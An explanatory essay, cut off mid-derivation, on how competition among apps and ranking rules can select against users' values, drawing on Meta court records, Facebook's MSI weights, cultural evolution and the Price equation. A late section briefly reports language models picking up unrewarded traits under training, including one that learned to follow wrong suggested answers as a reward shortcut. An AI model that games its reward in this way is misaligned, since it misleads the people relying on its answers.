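# When competition among technologies selects against human values: how to identify, measure and correct it

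## What it means for technologies to be selected against human values

Apps, devices and other products compete for users, money and attention, and over time some designs become common while others disappear. The designs that become common are not necessarily the ones people would choose after careful thought, or if they could decide together. One way to study this gap is the theory of cultural evolution, which treats habits, ideas and tools as things that people copy from one another with small changes, so that some variants become more common in a population and others less. In this theory, a *selection pressure* is a systematic tendency for people and firms to keep, copy or use variants with some trait more than variants without it. The pressure is *misaligned* when the trait reduces what the people affected value. It acts within a *technology ecosystem*, which is a set of competing products,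 the firms that make them, and the users and producers who depend on them. Social media is the best-studied case, partly because lawsuits and regulators have made the firms' own experiments public.

### The short-video feed

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with an app built around one endless page of short videos. An algorithm uses a user's past behaviour to predict which video she will most want to see next. Until then, Facebook and Instagram had mostly shown people posts from their friends. Meta, which owns both, added its own version, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the evidence for this history at length in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta as a monopolist and lost. TikTok had told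 Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

Meta also measured the effect of its copy by giving Reels to most Instagram users and withholding it from a control group. Users with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The head of Instagram testified that he could think of nothing else that had affected time spent nearly as much. By January 2025, posts from friends took up 7% of the time Americans spent on the app.

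Many users later regret the time they spend on social media. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) links infinite scrolling on short-video apps to longer use and later regret. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and collected survey answers on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual session length predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When both were in the same model, the coefficient on session length fell from 0.36 to 0.18. Ahmed and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling a feed or following recommendations. Their own sample was small and mostly undergraduates, and they recruited only heavy social media users, so the study can't show how common regret is in the population. They also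 didn't compare the same people with and without the feed.

In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, in part because a constant supply of new videos can push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram as well. According to Stanciuc (2026, *EU*), Meta must disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

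### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a process counts as evolution by selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness). None of these principles refers to genes, so we can ask whether an app meets them.

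Variation among technologies is easy to find. In 2018, for example, some feeds showed friends' posts while others showed strangers' videos. Firms also create variants deliberately when they show different versions of a product to different users.

Inheritance is harder to apply to apps, which have successors and imitators instead of offspring. Next month's release of Instagram will keep most of this month's, and a rival can study a feature and rebuild it, as Meta did with TikTok's feed. In both cases, the new product resembles the old one because it was based on it.

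Designs spread at different rates, and a design's *fitness* is how much its share grows from one period to the next, whatever its merit. In the two years to January 2025, Reels' share of the time Americans spent on Instagram more than tripled, while the share spent on friends' content fell by more than a third, according to figures before the District Court. Comparison with Meta's control group links at least some of Reels' growth to the feature itself.

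Lewontin later changed the wording in a way that matters for products. His 1970 version required a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring, while a 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their *traits*. Suppose a small rival copies the endless feed perfectly but has too few videos, and too little data to choose among them. It has inherited the trait but not the fitness, so the design doesn't spread beyond the large firms. Lewontin also claimed in 1985 that the conditions are "necessary as well as sufficient", but it seems doubtful that they are sufficient. If every firm that copies a feature also weakens it slightly, the loss in copying can cancel the gain in use, and the population doesn't change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter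 Godfrey-Smith offers two new formulations because he thinks such summaries serve two different purposes. For technologies, the three conditions probably serve best as a checklist of what to look for before doing any calculations.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to recommendation algorithms. The second paper argues that competition produces a "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms that refuse addictive formats lose ground to platforms that adopt them. The Meta record fits the part about losing ground rather well. But harm is a separate claim that does not follow from Lewontin's conditions, because a safer child seat or a faster web browser can meet them just as easily.

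### Why sensible people copy harmful things

The theory of cultural evolution gives a reason why harmful designs often survive even when people could notice the harm. It starts from *social learning*, which means picking up a behaviour by watching others or being taught, rather than by trial and error. People can't test everything themselves, so they use rules of thumb about what or whom to copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of these rules in the 1980s, called them *transmission biases*.

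Under a content bias, people adopt something because of its own features, as they choose food for its sugar and fat. Under a prestige bias, they copy people whom others defer to. Under a conformity bias, they are more likely to copy the majority than its share of the group would predict. If 60% of a school class uses an app, a newcomer who copies one classmate at random has a 60% chance of adopting it, so on average the share stays level. A conformist newcomer has a higher chance than that, so the share rises.

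All of these rules are good most of the time. Finding things out for oneself takes effort and sometimes leads to injury, so an easy rule that is usually right can beat careful evaluation, even though it lets in some bad practices. Boyd and Richerson's core argument is that harmful practices can become common in a population even when each learner is doing about as well as anyone could with the information available.

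Prestige bias can spread useless or damaging habits along with useful ones, because a learner who sees someone successful can't tell which of that person's habits led to the success and so copies many of them. Traits that vary together like this are called *correlated traits*, and selection on one also changes the other. A useless or damaging habit spreads even faster if it helps people into positions where others will copy them. Boyd and Richerson's best-known example is the fall in birth rates in industrial societies. They hypothesize that people who have fewer children have more time for education and a career, so they are over-represented among the teachers and managers whom others imitate, and small families spread.

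In this example, small families are "maladaptive" only in the sense that they leave fewer descendants. Many parents with two children and a job they like got exactly what they wanted. The models show that sensible learners can end up far from a given standard, but whoever uses the models has to supply that standard. Someone who says that a feed is harmful needs evidence about the people who use it, as well as an account of how it spread.

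On a platform, software partly determines what gets copied. Many feeds show people whatever is predicted to get the most *engagement*, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such systems as taking over the selection environment for ideas from conversation, gossip and the press, and argues that the result can favour ideas that few would endorse. But as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes, with credit to Boyd and Richerson, practices that badly damage a community tend to vanish when that community loses out to others, and people can also steer their culture deliberately through schools, criticism and content moderation. Competition between communities is probably a weak check on global apps, because it requires some communities to go without the harmful practice, and more than 3 billion people use Facebook.

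### Drift, design and demand

A design can also become common without selection pressure. The simplest alternative explanation is *drift*, which is change by luck. If people copy one another at random, some variants will take over and others will vanish, with larger swings in smaller populations. A model of random copying alone reproduces the changing popularity of American baby names reasonably well. Growing popularity alone is therefore weak evidence of selection, and it should be compared with a *neutral baseline*, in which people copy and change variants but favour none. Four large apps are a very small population, so their convergence on one design would prove little if it were the only evidence. Meta's control group is much better evidence, because a 48% gap in a test on most of Instagram's users is very unlikely to be luck.

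Deliberate design is harder to separate from selection. Managers at Meta chose to build Reels, and Boyd and Richerson allow for such choices with *guided variation*, in which people adjust what they have learned towards some goal and then pass on the adjusted version. If a firm that chose otherwise would have kept its users, the designers' own aims explain the outcome, and persuading the designers would change it. If it would have lost them, new designers would soon make the same choice. The evidence before the District Court points towards lost users. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the app and reduced Meta's revenue in the short term, yet the company pushed them everywhere to stop people leaving for TikTok. There was also testimony that with its old app Meta "would just be crushed", but this is weaker evidence than the forgone revenue because it came from the side whose defence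 was that competition is fierce.

Meta's apps would probably have moved somewhat towards strangers' videos even without a rival. The judge, James Boasberg, listed six causes of the change, and TikTok was one of them. The other five were that smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, mobile data got fast enough for video, recommendation algorithms improved, people's lists of friends became outdated, and people stopped posting in public, which left the apps with fewer friends' posts to show.

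The last alternative, and the most serious, is that users simply want what they are getting. Users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends. But when Facebook raised friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, time on the app barely changed in either group. Boasberg concluded that Meta was a profit-maximising company "giving its customers what they want". He also had evidence that people treat the apps as interchangeable, since users who lost access to TikTok during its brief US shutdown went mainly to Facebook and Instagram, as Lima-Strong (2025) recounts in *Key Excerpts*.

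Demand is itself one of the most common selection pressures, and it helps good products, such as good bread, to spread. On the demand reading, selection still occurs but isn't misaligned with human values. The ruling settles less on this point than it seems to, because it uses time on the app to measure what people want. Someone who meant to watch for five minutes and stayed for forty counts as a success in Meta's test and very likely as a regretful user in the survey by Ahmed and colleagues. This doesn't make the ruling wrong, because Boasberg had to decide whether Meta holds a monopoly, and for that purpose where users go matters much more than whether they are glad they went. Regret doesn't disprove demand either, since people regret eating dessert and still want it. How to weigh what people do against what they say they want is a separate measurement problem.

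### Three readings of "human values"

Anyone who calls a pressure misaligned needs to say what it is misaligned with, and the literature is imprecise about this. For instance, *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) contrasts what engagement-trained algorithms deliver with users' "reflective preferences and collective welfare", as if preferences and welfare always went together. At least three readings of "human values" are specific enough to measure.

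One reading of "human values" is what people endorse on reflection. Researchers can measure this by asking people, when they aren't using a product, whether they would choose it again. Surveys of regret measure it roughly. Another reading is wellbeing, which includes mood, sleep, life satisfaction and symptoms of depression, whatever the person thinks of the product. There is plenty of evidence on wellbeing, but it is mostly correlational. For example, studies link compulsive social media use to depression and anxiety, but unhappy people may scroll more. The third reading is what people would choose together if the decision bound everyone. It needs separate treatment because the value of many products to one person depends on who else uses them.

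An invented example shows how individual reflection, wellbeing and collective choice can lead to different conclusions about the same technology. Thirty pupils in a class all use the same video app. On careful reflection, each of them would keep it, because leaving alone would mean missing the jokes and weekend plans shared there. A wellbeing survey finds no average effect, because a few lonely pupils feel better for the app, a few others sleep worse, and the two roughly cancel. Then the teacher holds a vote on whether the whole class should drop the app, and twenty-two vote yes. The results differ even though no pupil has made a mistake or answered dishonestly.

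The interpretation we choose also determines which remedies could work. If people regret their own use, a timer or a better default setting might be enough. In the class of thirty, a timer would not help, because every pupil could already delete the app and has good reason not to.

### The order of work

Anyone who suspects that competition is selecting against human values in a particular technology has to begin by describing the ecosystem: which variants exist, who copies whom, and what makes a variant disappear. This description is needed to calculate where selection leads if nothing intervenes. The next step is to measure what people want and what the ranking system rewards, because misalignment is a gap between the two. Experiments can then test whether the gap changes anything for a whole society, such as its level of political hostility, and they may show that it changes little. With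 newer products, especially AI assistants and agents, it is better to look for the same pressure early, before business models and habits have settled around it. Some harmful pressures fade without help as users learn or rivals offer something better, so anyone planning a correction should first judge whether the pressure will persist. The choice of remedy comes last because it depends on who does the selecting, and a rule aimed at one firm will do little if its rivals can pick up the users it loses.

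## Describing an ecosystem: what varies, what is copied and what survives

At least four kinds of thing compete on social media. Posts compete for a place in people's feeds, and the people and organisations behind them compete for an audience. Inside each firm, versions of the ranking rule compete to become the one every user gets. Platforms compete for users. A description of the ecosystem should treat these levels separately, because a trait that helps at one level can hurt at another. For example, a vicious argument in the comments can lift a post to the top of the feed but also make some readers close the app.

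At each level, we need to know what the variants are, how people copy them, what determines which ones survive, how long a round of selection takes and who could intervene. The table gives rough answers for social media.

| Level | Variants | How they spread | What decides survival | Length of a round | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and styles | Topics, tones, formats, meme templates | Users reshare a post or write their own version | Place in the feed and users' responses | Hours to days | Users, moderators, ranking engineers |
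| Producers | Publishers, parties, paid creators, ordinary users | Newcomers imitate successful accounts, and existing accounts change their habits | Reach, and the income, votes or standing it brings | Months | Editors, party leaders, advertisers |
| Ranking rules | Weights, signals, demotions | Engineers modify the current rule and release the new one to everybody | Effect on the firm's chosen metrics | Weeks to years | Executives, regulators |
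| Platforms | Apps and their main features | Rivals rebuild a feature | Users, time and revenue | Years | Owners, legislators, competition authorities |

The levels are connected because a firm's metrics determine which ranking rule survives, and the ranking rule helps determine which posts do. Someone who looks only at posts therefore can't tell why angry ones spread. The cause could be human nature, or it could be a ranking rule that gives extra credit for angry responses, as Facebook's did for about three years.

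### How A/B tests select ranking rules

Firms choose among ranking rules largely with A/B tests. Engineers give a changed version of the product to a random group of users, leave another group with the old version, and compare the results. According to Facebook's *News Feed FYI*, the company constantly tests ranking updates, releases some of those that work well worldwide, and drops the rest. This is a fairly pure form of selection, because the firm creates variants on purpose, keeps a few and builds the next round on them, and random assignment removes much of the luck that affects competition in an ordinary market.

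But "work well" means whatever the firm measures, and the tests also miss how publishers respond to a change. If a test covers 1% of users, publishers still reach the other 99% under the old rule, so they have little reason to change what they write. They adapt after the launch. A change can therefore pass a well-run test and still do harm a year later, which is probably part of what happened with one of Facebook's biggest ranking changes.

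### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, but they "never really figured out why metrics declined", one data scientist later said. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported this from internal company documents.

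In January 2018 Facebook announced a new ranking rule for the News Feed, the main stream of posts on the site. Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, explained that software would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that watching video passively was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Concern for wellbeing and the decline in engagement may both have motivated the change, though the company said much less in public about the decline. An employee in a training video spoke of an "ethical duty" and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

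The new rule needed a number to maximise, which Facebook called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of response should count. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and they looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to see how much the recipients posted afterwards. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the resulting weights for the first half of 2018:

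- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, earned 5.
- A reply to an event invitation earned 15 (Hagey and Horwitz put some of these replies at 30).
- A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. It needed at least five different words or word fragments, or else a photo or video in the case of messages and reshares.

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

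Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes and two long comments from friends, whose responses count in full. Its score is 60 + 60 = 120 points. A post attacking a politician gets 10 likes, 8 angry reactions and 12 long comments, for a score of 10 + 40 + 360 = 410. If all the responses to the political post come from strangers, its score falls to 123, which is still higher than the photo's, with about half as many responses. The formula does not take into account what a comment says, so an insult earns as much as a condolence of the same length. The surveys probably could not have caught this, because the internal account of them mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments.

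By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from 2019 that lists time spent on News Feeds among the gains. These may be different measures. In repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. Facebook kept the rule anyway, which suggests that it gave more weight to its metrics than to the surveys.

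Producers quickly noticed the new rule's effects. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at the online publisher BuzzFeed and by 53% at Topix, a site for local forums, compared with the previous six months. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of their successes was a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which got 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the rule had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly but that "you use what works", and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

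These reports are suggestive, but each has a weakness. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and wanted the rule changed. A party that campaigns negatively has an interest in blaming the platform, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, with no comparison to its leaflets or its posts elsewhere. An outside firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. An internal memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. This correlation doesn't show that the comments led to the clicks, since a shocking story can cause both.

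Better evidence comes from what happened when Facebook removed parts of the rule. One part boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was first used to choose posts, but by then it was also used to choose ranking rules, so Facebook was likely to reject any correction that lowered MSI, whatever else the correction achieved.

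The angry reaction had a different history, which *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed reducing the weight of "angry", but managers stopped the plan at the last minute because they were wary of treating some emotions differently from others. In 2020 all reactions fell to 1.5 likes, and that September "angry" went to zero while "love" and "sad" rose to two. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

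Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. That seems right for this one weight, but other corrections might still involve trade-offs. People clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so angry reactions were a tiny part of total activity.

Other parts of the formula could also defeat a correction. Facebook could halve the score of a post its software flagged as bad, but scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while rare posts reached a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

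Facebook disputed the picture that the leaks gave. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This is fair, but staff had made a smaller claim, that publishers and parties had changed what they posted. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested it three times on some of its users before launch. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. That is surely true of some of them, although the drawback that Zuckerberg named in 2020 was a loss of MSI, the metric in dispute.

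The company eventually went further for politics. From August 2021 it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and it made the change global in July 2022, according to the dated log in Stepanov and Gupta (2021), *Political Content in Feeds*. In surveys, people who had the new version reported seeing less content that they didn't value. But the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the trade publication Social Media Today, reported that views of high-quality news fell more than views of less trusted outlets and that complaints about misinformation rose. Meta announced a new approach in January 2025, and in *Our Approach to Political Content* it now promises to treat politics more like any other subject. It is hard to tell whether competition drove this reversal, which also came two weeks before a change of government in Washington.

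### How short video spread between platforms

Copying between platforms is slower and easier to observe. *Short Video Format as Ubiquitous Artifact* (2026) recounts how Instagram copied Snapchat's disappearing "Stories" in August 2016. Vine, an early short-video platform, became hugely popular in 2013 but was defunct four years later. After TikTok succeeded, Meta and YouTube copied its short-video format, Snapchat added Spotlight, and Twitter tried a feed of video-only tweets.

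The format has since spread beyond social media. Ray and Scott report in *Everybody Is Building TikTok Now* that HBO Max has added a vertical feed of trailers and clips, following Netflix, Disney Plus and Peacock. They also report that Facebook is testing a version that opens straight into full-screen video. Reels came out about two years after TikTok's American launch, and HBO Max's feed came out about eight years after it.

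Vine shows why a description should track a design separately from the firm that made it. Short video became very popular even though Vine, an early promoter of the format, failed. The distinction also matters when a government bans a platform. When India banned TikTok, people moved to YouTube and Meta's apps, according to the law firm Kellogg Hansen, much as Americans did during the app's brief shutdown. Banning one app would therefore probably do little to change the share of time people spend on short video.

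A new vertical feed isn't necessarily another addictive product, though, because the same visible feature can be under different selection pressures on different platforms. HBO Max's feed, for example, offers scenes from shows that the viewer can then start watching, so the company gains if she stops scrolling.

### Do platforms that refuse lose?

The "survival of the most addictive" claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* implies that platforms that refuse addictive designs fall behind their competitors, but the passage names no platform that refused. A few partial cases exist, and the evidence from them is mixed.

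The best documented case is Facebook itself, because the 2018 change also meant showing people less video. Daily use mostly rose even so, but in April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day, and that recommending more video could make up the loss. By September it had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Facebook launched Reels two years later. This looks a lot like the process the paper describes, and it happened inside a firm whose chief executive had publicly announced a move in the opposite direction.

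LinkedIn is a weaker example. It withdrew its immersive video feed and is now expanding it again outside the United States, as Gamble notes in a newsletter on social media.

BeReal, an app built around one spontaneous photo a day, offers its users little to scroll through. The trade publication Digiday suggested that its popularity might be waning, which fits the claim that apps fail if they aren't addictive. But Friendster, MySpace and Google+ also lost popularity, and their decline isn't usually blamed on a lack of addictive design. Vine failed even though its format later became dominant in the industry. TikTok and Meta both copied BeReal's idea, and in 2026 Instagram launched another feature resembling it. Large platforms seem to copy whatever is attracting users, including designs that take up little of users' time.

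Not all platforms depend on hours of scrolling. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, suggests that newsletter services such as Substack reward accuracy and sustained argument because readers subscribe and come back, although he notes that nobody has yet studied them. He expects strong competition elsewhere, so if a platform became more accurate but less stimulating, its users might leave for one that suits their goals better. He predicts this from his theory and gives no example of it happening.

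The claim seems roughly right for large, advertising-funded feeds that compete for the same free hours, if "lose" means a smaller share of people's time. There is little evidence that refusing makes a platform fail. Some harmful features also survive without competitive pressure, as the weight on angry reactions did for at least a year after staff proposed cutting it. Choosing remembered failures after the fact will make almost any theory look good, so a proper test would list all the platforms launched in some period, classify their designs without knowing their outcomes, and then compare those outcomes.

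### Producers' goals and altered copies

Acerbi also has a more basic objection to describing social media as a process of copying and selection. He thinks researchers focus too much on what makes people receive and pass on a message, and too little on why anyone posts. People post to look competent, to show which side they are on, or to join in with their friends, and the spread of the message is often a by-product. He cites a comparison of reading and sharing on the BBC website, where the most-read category was accidents and disasters but people mostly shared stories about social welfare, science and technology. If sharing were a process of copying, the most attractive stories should spread most, but the difference makes sense if people share what reflects well on them.

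His other point is that people usually change what they pass on. A study of Facebook memes from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste text, found more than 470,000 identical copies of one message about health care. Yet on average 11 in 100 copies differed from the original. If the risk of a change is the same each time a message is copied, only about 31% of messages are still intact after ten steps (0.89 to the tenth power). Many of the changes were deliberate. Some users turned the message into a complaint about taxes, and others into a joke about people who can't afford a beer.

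Selection requires only that some trait persists, not that whole posts are copied faithfully, so this is not a serious problem for the theory. A trait can persist while the wording changes completely. In the Polish case, the party's staff wrote new posts with a goal of their own in mind, without needing to copy any, and the share of negative posts rose because negativity served that goal under the new rule. So Acerbi seems right about how the change came about, but his account still includes the selection pressure from the ranking rule, as part of the environment that producers adapt to.

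His objection does change what a description has to contain. It should state what each group of producers wants, and whether and how they are paid. Acerbi predicts that accounts that earn money from their posts respond faster to engagement figures than accounts that don't, which gives us a way to check how much the reward matters. The description should also record what people change when they copy, and in which direction.

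The description should also divide a platform into communities, because the same software can reward different things in different places. Political groups on X reward moralised attacks, but a study of archaeologists on X found that good news and professional achievements did better than confrontation. This variety may be one reason models that predict engagement from content typically explain only 10% to 20% of the variation, and sometimes much less.

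Finally, the description should distinguish producers who change from producers who are replaced. Acerbi cites a study of Reddit in which rising polarisation came largely from the arrival of already polarised users, and much less from changes in existing users. From the outside, either process would look like a platform making people more extreme. In the Polish case, the same party changed its habits, so restoring the old ranking rule might well bring the old habits back. If moderate parties had instead left Facebook and harsher ones had replaced them, someone would have to persuade the moderates to return as well as restore the rule.

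## Calculating where selection leads

Once we know which designs exist and how fast each one is growing, we can calculate how competition changes the average quality of the things people use. George Price published the formula for this in 1970. It applies to any population in which later items descend from earlier ones, and to any trait that can be expressed as a number. For technologies, the most useful trait is a design's value to people, under whichever definition of "human values" the investigator has chosen.

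### The Price equation

The change in average value over one period is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where

- z is a design's value to people, and z̄ is the average value, counting each design in proportion to its share of use.
- w is a design's growth factor, which is its use at the end of the period divided by its use at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Dividing w by w̄ gives the growth in the design's share, which is its fitness.
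- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and value. It is positive if the more valuable designs tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. To get it, take the average of w times z and subtract w̄ times z̄.
- Δz is the change in a design's own value during the period, and E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz.

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance term *selection* and the other term *transmission*. Selection is the change caused by some designs gaining share while others lose it. Transmission is all other change, such as when a design gets worse because its owner revises it.

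Here is an invented example with three feed designs, scored out of 10 for their value to users.

| Design | Share at start | Growth factor | Value | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts in date order | 50% | 1.0 | 8 | 43% |
| Friends' posts ranked by engagement | 30% | 1.2 | 6 | 31% |
| Endless video from strangers | 20% | 1.5 | 3 | 26% |

The average value at the start is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.40, and the average growth factor is 1.16. The average of w times z is 7.06, so the covariance is 7.06 − 1.16 × 6.40 = −0.364. Dividing by 1.16 gives −0.31, so the average value falls from 6.40 to 6.09. Nobody made any of the designs worse. People use the date-ordered feed exactly as much as before, but its share fell because use of the others grew.

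Suppose that the firms also imitate each other's worst habits, so that every design loses 0.2 points during the period. The transmission term is then −0.20, the total fall is 0.51, and the average ends at 5.89. If only the video feed had got worse, by one point, the transmission term would have been −0.26, although that feed started with only 20% of use. Changes to fast-growing designs count for more because more people end up using them. In biology the selection and transmission terms often have opposite signs, according to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011). The same could happen here, but designers would have to improve every feed by 0.31 points to keep the average at 6.40.

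Gardner also shows that the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of growth against value, multiplied by the variance in value. In the example the slope is −0.1, so each extra point of value goes with a growth factor 0.1 lower, and the variance is 3.64. Selection on value therefore stops if all the designs reach the same value, whether high or low. An industry in which every app has the same endless feed would show no selection against value, even though its apps all had low value.

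### Averages, newcomers and luck

People aren't necessarily worse off when the average falls. Total use in the example grew by 16%, so the total value people got from feeds rose from 6.40 to 7.06. The additional use was worth about 4.1 points per unit (0.66 divided by 0.16). People lost by the change if they would otherwise have spent that time on something worth more, such as sleep, and probably gained if they would have been bored in a queue. The equation can't determine whether they gained or lost because it includes only the designs, not the rest of people's lives.

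The two terms also help separate producers who change from producers who are displaced by others. When the Polish party made its own posts more negative, that was transmission at the level of producers. If harsher parties had grown while milder ones shrank, that would have been selection. The already polarised users who arrived on Reddit fit neither term, because they didn't descend from anyone already there. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions a more general form that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith derived in 2008, which allows for immigration. An investigator who uses the simple form on a platform with many newcomers should at least count them separately.

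Luck is harder to deal with because it can affect the covariance as well as the remainder. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the equation to changes in the rules of online communities, and calls the covariance "selective" and the remainder "stochastic". This labelling risks mistaking luck for selection. If the video feed happened to launch in the week a celebrity joined, its growth factor would be high and the covariance could be negative without any systematic tendency. Gardner's solution is to use *expected* growth, averaged over the ways things could have gone. Nobody observes this directly, but repeated launches, randomised tests and a neutral baseline all help to estimate it.

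### Traits that move together

The covariance in the example doesn't show that anyone selected against value. Users may have chosen the video feed for some other feature that tends to come with low value. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold dealt with this problem in *The measurement of selection on correlated characters* (1983). Their rule is

Δz̄ = Gβ

where Δz̄ is now a list of changes, one for each trait. β is a list of selection pressures, each of which is the effect of one trait on fitness while the other traits stay fixed. G is a table of the variances and covariances of the inherited parts of the traits. For products, that means the parts that survive copying.

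Take two traits of a feed: how long it holds people's attention, and how satisfied they are an hour later. Measure both in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose that they are correlated at −0.4 and that copies keep both traits intact. Competition rewards attention with a strength of 0.5 and ignores satisfaction. Then

- attention changes by 1 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × 0 = +0.5
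- satisfaction changes by (−0.4) × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = −0.2

Satisfaction falls by a fifth of a standard deviation, although no user or firm selected against it. After five such rounds it would be down by a whole standard deviation, unless the correlation weakened or someone added a penalty that reversed the covariance. If the correlation were +0.4, the same competition for attention would make people more satisfied, and it would be a mistake to object to it.

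How long the correlation between two traits lasts depends on its cause. Sometimes one mechanism produces both traits. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) gives an example in which AI agents became less accurate when the market rewarded only brevity. A correlation can also be an accident of history. If every firm that copied TikTok's feed also copied its autoplay setting, the two features would be correlated across the industry, but any one firm could separate them by changing a default.

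Some experimental evidence suggests that an untargeted trait can change in this way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person". If the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion. If they were right 25% or 10% of the time, they had almost no effect on it by the end. This makes sense, because with four options, being right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. The covariances, added up over the training run, matched the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. The trait looks more like a shortcut than a pure side effect, since following a good suggestion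 did earn rewards. Even so, someone who checked only whether the model's answers were correct would have missed a large change in how often it followed suggestions.

### Goodhart's law

Engagement, profit and publication counts stand in for things that are harder to observe. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) connects the law with cultural evolution by treating the measure as fitness, since the practices of those who score well on it spread. The paper gives practical reasons why the measure and the goal diverge. A competition has to rank people on a single scale, the judges have limited time and money, and long-term results are known too late.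 Journal editors, for example, usually have to decide whether to accept a study before they know whether it will replicate, and a three-week A/B test can't show whether users will be glad to have a feature next year.

A little algebra shows when this does damage. Write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is everything else that the measure picks up. If growth rises in proportion to M, selection changes the average of G in proportion to

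Cov(M, G) = Var(G) + Cov(ξ, G)

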